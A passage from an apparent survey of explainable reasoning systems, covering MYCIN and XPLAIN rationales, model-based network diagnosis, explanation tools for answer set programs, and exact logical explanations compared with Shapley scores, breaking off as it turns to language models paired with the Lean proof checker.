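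XPLAIN's record is better evidence than a justification added to a finished program, because the stated reasons helped determine the code. But the record goes back only as far as the knowledge people supplied, so XPLAIN can't justify its causal facts or general methods. The developer also has to supply numbers such as 0.8, so XPLAIN can explain why high calcium calls for a lower dose but not why the dose should fall by a fifth. Nor can it explain the checks on how several findings combine, although Swartout acknowledges that whether their effects add together is a medical question.

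Writing the program this way also exposed a medical mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as making patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout rebuilt the program, myxedema failed the test for whether its effect could be added to those of other conditions. The medical literature showed that myxedema instead slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The old program's explanation had faithfully reported that it reduced the dose for myxedema, but gave readers no reason to suspect the error.

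### Reasons as design rationale

Clancey originally thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In the 1993 paper *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey instead calls it a "design rationale" and argues that people can give any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. A good rationale should describe what was wrong with the previous version when people used it, because its purpose is to help people improve the program.

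On this view, the account of blackened teeth is one argument for keeping the tetracycline rule, which people can reconsider when a child is dangerously ill. The account is not part of MYCIN's reasoning, so a better explanation facility could not have uncovered it.

Clancey's later view also applies to the strategy in NEOMYCIN. The researchers reconstructed much of it from MYCIN's rules, consulting the people who had written them for many hours. The strategy is an after-the-fact rationale for how those people ordered the clauses, but it does describe NEOMYCIN's computation, because NEOMYCIN runs it.

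XPLAIN's record is also partly a reconstruction. It was made while the new advisor was being written, but Swartout chose the facts and methods partly to reproduce what the old advisor did, so for the old advisor they are an after-the-fact account. The old code could have had other origins, just as a different medical argument could lead to the same dose reduction.

Swartout's discussion of myxedema comes closest to the kind of rationale Clancey recommends, because it identifies a fault in the earlier program and explains the change. Swartout also proposed having XPLAIN keep old versions of a program and record why they changed. One version of the advisor, for example, cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one made a smaller cut for a smaller shortage. With such a record, a physician who remembered the old version could learn why the recommended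 dose had changed.

The program could use the same records to give what Swartout calls "white lies", explaining the simple threshold first and the sliding scale afterwards, as a teacher might. The first explanation would be faithful only to an earlier version of the program, so the physician would not have a faithful explanation of the current version until reaching the second.

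## A logic program that diagnoses a small network

MYCIN's rules came from physicians' experience of which findings go with which diseases. A program can also diagnose a fault by comparing how a system behaves with a description of how it should behave. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave this approach, called model-based diagnosis, a general logical form. It needs only a description of the parts and how they fit together, not a record of past failures.

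In this example, a monitoring computer checks two hosts, A and B, by sending each a message and waiting for an answer. All messages pass through switch s. Link a connects the switch to host A, and link b connects it to host B. One morning, neither host answers.

### From silence to suspects

Reiter's method starts with a list of components that might fail (here s, a and b), a description of the system and a set of observations. The description is that A answers if s and a both work, and B answers if s and b both work. The observations are that neither host answers.

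A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the description and the observations. A's silence makes {s, a} a conflict set, and B's silence makes {s, b} one. The set {s, a, b} is also a conflict set, but it adds no information to the two smaller ones.

Every conflict set contains at least one faulty component, so a diagnosis must include a member of each. A set that does this is called a hitting set, and it is minimal if no member can be removed without missing a conflict set. The minimal hitting sets here are {s} and {a, b}. The set {s, a} also hits both conflict sets, but a is unnecessary. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components such that assuming they are faulty and all others work is consistent with the description and the observations. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

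His algorithm does not need a full list of conflict sets in advance. It requests them one at a time from a theorem prover, a program that checks whether statements contradict each other:

1. The prover finds the conflict set {s, a}, so the algorithm considers s and a as possible faults.
2. If s is faulty, the prover finds no conflict among the other components, so {s} is a diagnosis.
3. If a is faulty, the prover finds the conflict set {s, b}, so the algorithm considers adding s or b.
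4. Adding s gives {a, s}, which contains the diagnosis {s}, so the algorithm drops it. Adding b removes all conflict, so {a, b} is a diagnosis.

To rank the two, an operator needs failure rates. Rodler (2020), in *Sound, Complete, Linear-Space, Best-First Diagnosis Search*, gives the usual formula, which assumes that components fail independently. It multiplies the failure rates of the components in the diagnosis by the chances that each of the others works. With a failure rate of 1 per cent for the switch and 5 per cent for each link:

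- {s}: 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.009025
- {a, b}: 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002475

A failed switch is therefore about 3.6 times as likely as two failed links. If both links ran through the same trench, one digger could cut them together, so their failures would not be independent and {a, b} might be the more likely diagnosis.

### If B answers

Suppose the monitor has checked only A. The only minimal conflict set is then {s, a}, and the diagnoses are {s} and {a}. If B is also silent, {a} no longer explains every observation, and {a, b} replaces it. New evidence can thus create diagnoses as well as eliminate them. In Reiter's example of a circuit with three multipliers and two adders, a single unexpected reading rules out all four diagnoses and produces four larger ones.

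If B answers instead, there is no second conflict, and both {s} and {a} remain possible. By Rodler's formula, {a} is now about 5.2 times as likely as {s}. The switch is still a suspect even though B's answer came through it, because the description covers only working components and doesn't specify how a faulty one behaves. De Kleer and Williams (1987) state in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* that a faulty component may still behave correctly on some inputs. For instance, a switch with one dead port could carry B's messages but not A's.

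*Integrating multiple observation sets into consistency-based diagnosis* (2021) calls this approach consistency-based and contrasts it with abductive diagnosis, which uses knowledge of how components behave when they fail. If the operator adds the assumption that a broken component passes no messages, B's answer shows that s and b work, and only {a} remains. The report "link a is broken" would look the same with or without this assumption.

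### The network as an answer set program

In answer set programming, people describe a problem as a set of logical rules, and a general-purpose solver searches for solutions. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, mention a program that assigns the workers of a large Italian seaport to teams. The network needs only 12 rules:

1. broken(s) ← not works(s)
2. works(s) ← not broken(s)
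3. broken(a) ← not works(a)
4. works(a) ← not broken(a)
5. broken(b) ← not works(b)
6. works(b) ← not broken(b)
7. down(A) ← broken(s)
8. down(A) ← broken(a)
9. down(B) ← broken(s)
10. down(B) ← broken(b)
11. ← not down(A)
12. ← not down(B)

The arrow means "if", so under rule 7, A is down if the switch is broken. The word "not" means negation as failure, so "not works(s)" holds when the program cannot derive works(s). This is weaker than having evidence that the switch is faulty. Rules 1 and 2 together allow either a broken switch or a working one. Rules 11 and 12 encode the observations. They have nothing to the left of the arrow, which makes them constraints, and they reject any solution in which A or B is not down.

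A solution is called an answer set. One candidate is the set broken(s), works(a), works(b), down(A) and down(B). To test it, we first delete every rule with a "not" condition that it contradicts, such as rule 2, which requires "not broken(s)". We then remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, which turns rule 1 into the fact broken(s). A candidate is an answer set if it is exactly what the resulting rules produce and it violates no constraint, and this one meets both conditions.

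Each of the three components can be broken or working, which gives eight combinations, and five of them pass the test. Two are the diagnoses {s} and {a, b}, and the other three add unnecessary faults to {s}. To model the case where B answers, the operator replaces rule 12 with "← down(B)". The program then has a single answer set, in which only link a is broken. This result follows from rules 9 and 10, which encode the assumption that a broken component always blocks traffic.

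### The explanation graph

The tool xclingo explains an answer set by drawing a graph. *Explanation Graphs for Stable Models of Labelled Logic Programs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023) defines the graph that xclingo's second version uses. Each true statement is a node, labelled with a rule that produces it. Arrows run from the statements that the rule requires to the node. The graph may not contain a cycle, and no rule may label two nodes.

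For the answer set in which the switch is broken, the node "broken(s)" is labelled with rule 1. An arrow labelled with rule 7 runs from it to "down(A)", and another labelled with rule 9 runs from it to "down(B)". The nodes "works(a)" and "works(b)" have no arrows. The programmer can attach a sentence to each rule, so that the user reads "Host A is down" and, indented below it, "Switch s is broken".

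Every arrow is correct, but the graph leaves out the evidence for the diagnosis. No arrow leads to "broken(s)", because the only condition in rule 1 is negative and xclingo draws only positive conditions. Rules 11 and 12 don't appear either, since a constraint produces no statement. The graph therefore shows why the hosts are down if the switch is broken, but not why the program diagnoses a broken switch.

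If someone turned on a lamp 100 steps ago and nobody has touched it since, a full account of why it is on could list every way in which it was not turned off. Cabalar and Muñiz leave out these negative conditions, arguing that they belong in the answer to a different question, "why is the lamp not off?"

### How the solver found the answer

The graph also does not show the search. *GPU-based parallelism for ASP-solving* describes how solvers such as clingo, which xclingo relies on, alternate between guessing a statement and propagating its consequences.

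If a contradiction appears, the solver analyses it, records a new constraint that rules out its cause, and jumps back to an earlier point. *Heuristics in Conflict Resolution* (2010) describes the same loop for the solver clasp.

The 12 rules are too simple to produce a contradiction, so suppose the operator adds a rule 13, "← broken(a), broken(b)", because the links take separate routes and a double break seems out of the question. One run of the solver might then go like this:

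1. It guesses works(s).
2. With the switch working, only a break in link a can bring A down, so it infers broken(a). Rule 13 then excludes a break in link b, which leaves nothing to bring B down. This violates rule 12.
3. It traces the contradiction back to the guess and records that works(s) cannot hold. *Conflict Generalisation in ASP* (2020) describes this step as starting from the violated constraint and replacing its parts with the reasons that led to them.
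4. It returns to the state before the guess and infers broken(s). It then guesses that both links work.

Another run might guess broken(s) first and never meet a contradiction. Unlike the first run, it would not establish that the switch must be broken. But both runs end with the same answer set and therefore the same graph.

The graph shows why the answer follows from the rules, not how the solver found it, so it is not mechanistically faithful to the solver's run. After the search is over, xclingo takes the finished answer set, writes a second answer set program whose solutions are the possible explanation graphs, and has clingo solve it. Cabalar and Muñiz prove that this second program yields exactly the graphs that meet their definition, which guarantees that each graph is a valid argument from the rules.

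For many purposes a valid argument is enough. An operator who wants to know whether a broken switch would account for both silent hosts can check two arrows and ignore the search. But the graph doesn't show why the solver reported the switch before the two links. The order depends on the solver's guesses, which follow heuristics, as *GPU-based parallelism for ASP-solving* (2019) notes. The 12 rules contain no failure rates, so an operator who assumes the first answer is the most probable misunderstands the program, even if the switch is in fact the likelier fault.

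### A tree that comes from the search

The system s(CASP) instead starts from a question and works backwards through the rules, much as MYCIN did (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020, *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*). Its explanation is a tree of the steps in the successful proof, so the explanation and the answer come from the same process.

If asked whether A is down, s(CASP) would try rule 7, which requires the switch to be broken. Rule 1 says the switch is broken if nothing shows that it works. Only rule 2 could show that it works, and rule 2 requires the switch not to be broken, so the search returns to whether the switch is broken. Because this loop passes through an even number of negations, s(CASP) accepts the broken switch as an assumption. The tree would read roughly: A is down, because the switch is broken, because there is no evidence that the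 switch works, on the assumption that the switch is broken. A separate branch would show that the constraints hold, including the one that requires B to be down.

This is less tidy than xclingo's graph, but it shows that the broken switch is an assumption rather than a finding.

The tree still omits the attempts that failed, so it is not a full record of the search. Some of its steps also use rules that s(CASP) creates automatically to define when each statement is false. Users can hide these steps, which makes the tree easier to read but less complete. The order of the rules matters too, as it did in MYCIN. If rule 8 came before rule 7, s(CASP) would first attribute A's silence to link a and then, on checking rule 12, attribute B's to the switch. Its first answer would contain both faults, although the switch fault alone would explain both silences.

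Working from the question can also be much faster. Arias and colleagues tested a program that recommends treatments for heart failure, based on nearly 80 pages of rules. It had 1,024 answer sets for one patient, mostly because treatments unrelated to the question could be chosen or left out. The first version of xclingo took 1 minute 53 seconds to justify the choices in all of them, while s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds to find and justify the one partial answer required. The second version of xclingo computes explanations on demand, so the gap may now be smaller.

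### Why, why not, and why there is no solution

*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) compares 15 explanation methods by the questions they can answer. It notes that most are post hoc, so they must reconstruct the reasoning behind a result after the solver has produced it. The table applies the main questions to the network.

| Question | Example | Typical answer |
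|---|---|---|
| Why is this in the answer? | Why is A down? | A graph or tree of the rules that produce it |
| Why is this not in the answer? | Why is link a not broken? | The rules that block it, or an assumption that it is false |
| Why this and not that? | Why the switch and not both links? | The rules that would have to change |
| Why is there no answer? | Why can nothing explain A's silence? | A smallest set of rules that cannot all hold |

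Most tools can answer the first question, but their answers include different things. For the heart-failure program, s(CASP) listed the patient's disease stage, heart measurements, and the absence of any history that would make the drug dangerous. xclingo listed only the positive findings. A physician who wants to confirm that the program checked for these dangers needs s(CASP)'s answer.

"Why not" questions are harder, because an answer set leaves out many statements. Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023), in *Advancements in xASP, an XAI System for Answer Set Programming*, warn that assuming all of them to be false would be an "explanation by faith". Their tool, xASP2, looks for a small set of assumptions from which the rest follows. In their example, a program colours six connected points red, green or blue so that no neighbours match. The solution rejects 12 combinations of point and colour,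 but three assumptions are enough to derive everything else. For instance, point e is not green because its neighbour c is green, and c is green because the explanation assumes that it is neither red nor blue. In the network, the evidence does not rule out a fault in link a, so the only answer to "why is link a not broken?" is that this answer set assumes it works.

The answer to "why the switch and not both links?" depends on the program. With the original 12 rules, both diagnoses are possible, because no rule excludes a double break. Once the operator has added rule 13, a contrastive explanation would cite that rule, because removing it would make a double break possible again.

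Suppose a technician tests the switch and link a, finds that both work, and adds "← broken(s)" and "← broken(a)" to the program. The program then has no answer set. A debugging tool such as DWASP looks for a smallest set of rules that cannot hold together, which here consists of the two test results and rule 11. Removing any one of them would restore an answer set. Host B and link b are not involved. This is the conflict set {s, a} in another form, and Eiter and colleagues trace the idea back to model-based diagnosis.

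They also point out that many other questions can be turned into this one. To recover the evidence missing from xclingo's graph, we can keep the rest of the answer fixed, with both links working, forbid a broken switch, and ask why there is no solution. There is none because A is down and, with link a working, only a broken switch could have caused that. This is a much better answer to "why blame the switch?", though it still depends on the assumption that the links work.

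When a logic program has no solution, some solvers can also log a proof based on the clauses they generated during the search, and a separate checker can verify it. Such a proof is closer to a record of how the solver reached its result, but it is unclear how to present one to a non-expert.

### When a tool shows one justification of several

In one of the five answer sets, both the switch and link a are broken. Host A is down for two reasons, and xclingo can draw two graphs, one deriving "down(A)" from the switch and the other from the link. If the operator sees only the first graph and replaces the switch, B comes back but A does not. Every step in the graph is correct, but the operator has mistaken one sufficient reason for the only reason.

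In a medical example from Arias and colleagues, their program recommends a lens implant for Peter, a short-sighted student. It rules out laser surgery because he is short of money and because he is getting a corrective lens anyway. The proof needs only one of these grounds, so the tree shows only the first. A reader might conclude that Peter would have surgery if his parents were rich. Under the program's rules, surgery would then become possible, but there would still be an answer that ruled it out on the second ground.

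Showing every justification is often impractical. Cabalar and Muñiz describe a chain of firing squads, each with a captain and two riflemen. Each captain gives the signal on hearing a shot from the previous hill, which either rifleman there could have fired. With n squads, a single answer set has 2ⁿ explanations, so ten squads give 1,024.

Their remedy is to let the programmer hide steps, so that explanations which differ only in hidden details merge into one. In a program about marriages, this reduced 32 explanations to one. It also removed a line that explained why Brad is single by citing his wedding to Angelina. The program had used the wedding, but only to establish that Brad is a person. Hiding this step made the explanation more plausible by leaving out part of the derivation. That is reasonable here, but a programmer could also hide a step that the user needs to see.

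### The missing cable

Suppose the monitor connects to the switch through a cable that nobody included in the model. If the cable breaks, the monitor gets no response from either host. The program reports that the switch is broken, and its graph correctly shows that a broken switch brings down A by rule 7 and B by rule 9. The explanation is faithful to the rules, but the diagnosis is wrong. Checking the graph more carefully would not reveal the error, because every step in it is valid.

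Reiter acknowledges that his theory needs a fixed list of the components that might fail, so it cannot handle certain faults in digital circuits that add a connection missing from the design. De Kleer and Williams likewise assume, when troubleshooting, that the model is correct and that a faulty part causes any mismatch. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, observe that programs cannot diagnose kinds of failure that are not among their hypotheses. A model can also leave out time. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) notes that people applied Reiter's theory mainly to circuits and other static systems, and extends it to richer hypotheses than a set of faulty parts.

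Further tests would eventually expose the gap. If the technician finds that the switch works and adds this result, the program moves on to its other diagnosis, {a, b}, with another faithful graph. The program has no diagnoses left only after the technician also finds a working link. Even then, a debugging tool can only list the rules and test results that clash, so somebody still has to realise that a component is missing.

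With the cable in the model, the conflict sets become {c, s, a} and {c, s, b}, and the minimal diagnoses are {c}, {s} and {a, b}. If the cable fails as often as the links, 5 per cent of the time, the most probable diagnosis is {c}, which the original program could not consider. It is about 5.2 times as likely as {s}.

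## Shapley scores compared with exact logical explanations

When a decision rule is small or written in logic, like the 12 rules of the network program, a reasoner can compute exactly which inputs are enough to settle an output. Researchers have checked Shapley scores, a popular way of rating how much each input matters, against these exact answers. The scores often give weight to inputs that the exact answers leave out, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the scores wrong or only easy to misread.

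### Inputs that settle an output

Suppose an alarm monitors two links, A and B, and sounds if either is down. Currently, A is down, B is up, and the alarm is sounding.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that fixes the output. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, base the formal definition on sufficiency. Let v be the current input and f the function the system computes. A set X is sufficient if

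for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

A sufficient set X is an abductive explanation if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. The only abductive explanation for the alarm is {A}, because the alarm sounds whenever A is down, regardless of B.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose change can alter the output while all the others keep their values. Here it is also {A}. If both links were down, there would be two abductive explanations, {A} and {B}, and one contrastive explanation, {A, B}, because both links would have to recover before the alarm stopped. (Each kind consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, as with diagnoses and conflict sets.)

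An input is relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. B is therefore irrelevant while A is down, although it would determine the output if A were up.

These explanations are behaviourally faithful by construction because they state what the system does on altered inputs, but they may not be mechanistically faithful. For example, the alarm's program might check B first, find that it is up, and only then check A. A trace of the program would include B, which the abductive explanation omits.

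### The Shapley score

In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain an output, researchers treat the inputs as the team. The value v(S) of a set of inputs S is the average output when those inputs keep their current values and the others vary. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

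where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. This is the same as revealing the inputs one at a time, noting how far the average output moves when i is revealed, and averaging over all possible orders.

For the alarm, let 1 stand for sounding and 0 for silence, and let all four combinations of the links be equally likely. The average output is 3/4 if nothing is known, 1 if A is known to be down, 1/2 if B is known to be up, and 1 if both are known. With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of 1/2:

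- A: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8
- B: ½ × (1/2 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −1/8

B has a non-zero score even though it is irrelevant. The score reflects that someone who knew nothing about A should think an alarm less likely after learning that B was up.

The size of B's score also depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If each link were down only 1 per cent of the time, A would score about 0.985 and B about −0.005, so the scores would mislead hardly anyone. The abductive explanation would still be {A}.

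### A decisive input that scores zero

A different function gives a more troubling result. It returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1, returns 4 at (0, 0) and returns 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ alone fixes it. The average output is 1.5 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known, 0.5 with x₂ known and 1 with both known, so the scores are:

- x₁: ½ × (1 − 1.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0
- x₂: ½ × (0.5 − 1.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −1/2

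The input x₁ determines the output but has a Shapley score of zero, while all the weight goes to x₂, which is irrelevant. The score for x₁ is zero because learning x₁ lowers the average output by half a point if x₂ is unknown and raises it by half a point if x₂ is known, and these two effects cancel.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a family of functions that includes this one. If the output is α whenever x₁ = 1, γ at (0, 0) and β at (0, 1), then x₁ scores α/2 − 3β/8 − γ/8. The score is exactly 0 only when these terms cancel, but a score near 0 is almost as misleading. For example, replacing the 4 with a 5 gives x₁ a score of −1/8 and x₂ a score of −5/8.

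One objection is that the outputs in such examples are often codes for classes, such as types of fault, and averaging codes makes no sense. Renumbering class 4 as class 2 would change the scores to 1/4 and −1/4 without changing the classifier. An analyst can avoid this by scoring whether the output is still 1, which gives x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0.

That resolves this example but not the general problem. B still gets a score in the alarm example, even though the alarm's output is already a yes or no. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) also construct a continuous function of two real-valued inputs, whose outputs are ordinary quantities. At the chosen point, the relevant input scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/2.

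### How often relevance and score disagree

Hand-built examples prove that failures are possible but don't show how common they are. In their paper on the inadequacy of Shapley scores, Huang and Marques-Silva therefore computed exact scores for all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no inputs, at each of the 16 possible combinations of input values.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
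| An irrelevant input has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant input scores 0 | 11.90% |
| A relevant input scores 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

These percentages overstate how often the failures occur, because a function counts even if it fails for only one of its 16 combinations of input values. Of the about 1.05 million individual outputs, 105,184 (10 per cent) had an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one, and at most about 4 per cent had a relevant input with a score of 0.

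Wrong rankings were often more common in models built from data. The researchers trained decision trees on six public data sets and found wrong rankings in between 3.1 and 59.4 per cent of cases. In the later paper, Huang and Marques-Silva found them in 19.7 per cent of cases for a published tree that diagnoses meningitis, 16.8 per cent for one that judges whether fruit is ripe, and 11.5 to 33.3 per cent for five decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin.

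One patient in the meningitis study was over five, had no vomiting and had no petechiae (small spots from bleeding under the skin). Age and the absence of vomiting were enough to determine the tree's output. Yet the absence of vomiting scored 0.04, while the absence of petechiae, which was irrelevant, scored −0.14. As with the link that was up, this value tends to lower the output but made no difference here. For two other patients, the place of residence was relevant but scored 0.

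All these figures treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is unrealistic for both symptoms and network links. They are good evidence that Shapley scores do not track relevance in small models, but the scores could fail more or less often on real patients.

Most users rely on SHAP, a program by Lundberg and Lee that estimates Shapley scores from samples. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's rankings of inputs with those from exact Shapley scores in 3,200 cases and found the same order in only 3.53 per cent. In about 70 per cent, more than four pairs of inputs were in the wrong order. A misleading SHAP ranking may therefore be due to the definition of the score, to the estimate or to both.

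### What the scores are meant to measure

Defenders of Shapley scores can reply that the scores are meant to divide up the difference between the actual output and the expected output, not to measure relevance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the scores add up to this difference. For the alarm, they add up to 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, which is the actual output of 1 minus the expected output of 3/4. On this view, an input that usually lowers the output should get a negative score even when another input already determines the output.

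The same work states that an input is guaranteed a score of 0 exactly when changing it never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. Changing link B does change the output when A is up, so its score of −1/8 does not violate the guarantee.

B's nonzero score does contradict an assurance that researchers gave in words. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes an early paper on the method, in which researchers wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. Most people would take "the prediction" to mean the one being explained. On that reading, B had no influence and should have scored 0.

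Huang and Marques-Silva reject this defence, writing that it would "mystify" them if the scores had any meaning that did not mislead decision-makers. This goes too far, because the change in the expected output is a clear quantity and some people want to know it. An engineer estimating how often the alarm will sound, for instance, can use the fact that B is up. But the defence helps less with the function in which x₁ scores 0, because even a reader who understands the definition cannot tell from the score whether x₁ has no effect or two large effects that cancel.

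Both sides see the choice of v(S), the value given to each set of inputs, as the central issue. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) points out that Shapley's axioms govern only how these values are combined into scores. The axioms do not justify using the average output as the value, and no method of combining values can correct for a badly chosen one. Létoffé and colleagues also attribute the misleading scores to this choice. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) had earlier argued that the scores are misleading because the formula counts some sets of inputs that it should exclude.

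### Reading the scores as causes

The dispute matters because many users read the scores as causal effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists typical claims from published papers, such as that a feature caused a prediction, or that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. None of these claims follows from a standard attribution method without strong extra assumptions.

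For the second function at (1, 1), switching x₁ to 0 changes the output to 0, while switching x₂ to 0 leaves it at 1, so the contrastive explanation, {x₁}, is correct. Someone who took the scores as causes would wrongly expect a change in x₂ to alter the output and a change in x₁ to do nothing.

Another mistake is to read an explanation of a model as evidence about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business research that used explanation methods, 94 per cent of it with SHAP. One example it gives is a claim that recommends features with positive average scores because they have positive effects on the outcome. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would not support this claim, because a model can use an input to predict an outcome that the input does not cause.

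*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a measurement G depends on both whether a patient has diabetes and another factor, C. C has no effect on diabetes, but high values of C get negative Shapley scores, as though C protected against it. A high C can also explain a high G, so a patient with a high G and a high C is less likely to be diabetic than one with a high G alone. A model that uses C in this way predicts well, and the negative score may describe the model faithfully, but raising a patient's C would not change whether the patient has diabetes. The paper's remedy is to build the causal structure into the score, which requires knowing that structure.

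Exact explanations have the same limit. "The output would change if A were up" is true of the alarm program, but repairing the real link might not silence the alarm if the program's reading of the link is wrong.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the size of SHAP scores for a model's internal features with the measured effect of intervening on those features. After allowing for how active each feature was, the rank correlation was 0.18 in the linear version of the experiment and 0.15 in the small neural network version. The scores carried some information about causal effect, but far too little to replace interventions.

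### Repairing the score

Huang and Marques-Silva first proposed replacing the Shapley formula with a method that lists every abductive explanation and ranks inputs by how often they occur, giving more weight to smaller explanations. An irrelevant input then always gets a score of 0. However, the number of explanations to list can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

A later repair, which Létoffé and colleagues describe, keeps the formula and replaces the average output:

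v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise

Under this definition, A scores 1 and B scores 0 when only A is down. If both links are down, each scores 1/2. In the other example, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. An input is irrelevant exactly when its score is 0, and renumbering the classes does not change the scores. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops related scores, including some based on the Banzhaf index, which, unlike the Shapley value, gives every set the same weight.

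The repair discards the information that B being up made an alarm less likely. It also treats a set that preserves the output in 999 of 1,000 situations as worthless, just like a set that leaves the output to chance. This strictness is right for a safety guarantee, but it throws away information that would be useful for a forecast.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program based on the new definition, on 11 data sets. They measured how closely the two agreed on the most important inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a data set of iris flowers. They conclude that the two programs' rankings have essentially no correlation, but the iris result doesn't support this. Low agreement also doesn't show which ranking is more useful, since the programs measure different things.

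### The cost of an exact answer

Computing exact Shapley scores requires averaging over all subsets of the inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this computation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The 25 input values of Pensieve, the video controller, have about 33.6 million subsets, and the Crafter agents' 104 editable inputs have about 2 × 10³¹.

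A single abductive explanation takes far fewer steps:

1. Fix every input at its current value.
2. Free one input and ask a solver whether any values of the free inputs can now change the output.
3. If they can, fix that input again. If they cannot, leave it free.
4. Repeat for each remaining input. The inputs that are still fixed form an abductive explanation.

For the alarm, freeing B changes nothing, so B stays free. Freeing A as well could silence the alarm, so A stays fixed. The order in which the links are freed can affect the result. With both links down, freeing A first gives {B}, and freeing B first gives {A}.

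Pensieve would need only 25 questions, but each covers every possible setting of the free inputs. Such questions are easy to answer for decision trees and some other models, but hard for neural networks in the worst case. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) argues that worst cases can be a poor guide, because modern solvers handle many problems that are hard in theory. That is a fair reason to try exact explanation on a large network, but it does not establish that it works.

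Finding all the relevant inputs is harder still. For one class of logical circuits, average-based Shapley scores are quick to compute, but deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete. If a score were 0 for irrelevant inputs and nonzero for relevant ones, computing it would be enough to decide relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore infer that no such score can be computed quickly for these circuits unless P = NP.

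For complex models, nuSHAP avoids the solver by checking sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. It took 49 seconds per image on the handwritten digits, compared with 281 for SHAP. nuSHAP treats a set of features as sufficient if no input in the sample contradicts it. An input outside the sample still might, so the explanation is only an estimate for the network, though it is exact for the sample.

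### Scores and exact reasons for agents

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) adapts Shapley scores to agents in the SVERL framework. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes three quantities the scores can divide among a state's features: the probability of an action, the return the agent can expect, and an estimate of that return. If an agent brakes with a probability of 0.9 when it knows every feature and 0.3 when it knows none, the features' scores for braking add up to the difference, 0.6. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers how to estimate such scores when exact ones are infeasible to compute.

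Only the Shapley scores for the action's probability directly concern the agent's choice. Scores for the return also depend on how the environment responds, and an estimate of the return may come from the critic rather than the actor.

The problem with the alarm also arises for policies. Suppose a policy brakes whenever either of two sensors detects an obstacle, and all four combinations of readings are equally common. If only the left sensor detects something, its Shapley score is 3/8 and the right sensor's is −1/8, although the policy would brake whatever the right sensor read. The paper on the 2025 framework warns that the framework's scores measure statistical contributions, not causal mechanisms. FAX likewise tests any claim about a Crafter agent that rests on Shapley scores alone.

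An exact explanation of the braking decision would need a proof that the policy brakes for every reading of the right sensor. This is easy to prove with two yes-or-no sensors, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports that such formal guarantees have become harder to provide for neural policies as the networks have grown.

The written rules that limit what an agent may do are a more promising target. A company's access rules might stop an agent from sending a file to an external domain, for example. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trains small language models to find an abductive explanation for such decisions. The models may run the rules on altered requests and check whether a set of inputs is sufficient, and an exact checker scores their answers. On three public sets of rules with three to ten inputs, 94 to 98 per cent of the answers were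 sufficient, but the share that were also minimal was 29 to 44 percentage points lower. If the external domain alone is enough to block the file, an answer that cites both the domain and the file's size is sufficient but not minimal, and it could lead a user to try again with a smaller file.

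## Language models that work with solvers and proof checkers

A solver can work directly on access rules and logic programs, but most questions are written in ordinary language. Many systems therefore pair a language model with a solver or proof checker. The language model translates the question into logic, the solver works out the answer, and a language model or a template puts the result into words. Each step can go wrong independently, and a checked proof guarantees only that the solver's step is correct.

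### One question in three steps

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if every step follows. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) show language models how to use Lean with a short example: "The cat is blue. If someone is blue then they are nice." The question is whether the cat is nice.

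1. Translation: the language model writes the fact Blue(cat), the rule that Blue(x) implies Nice(x) for every x, and the goal Nice(cat).
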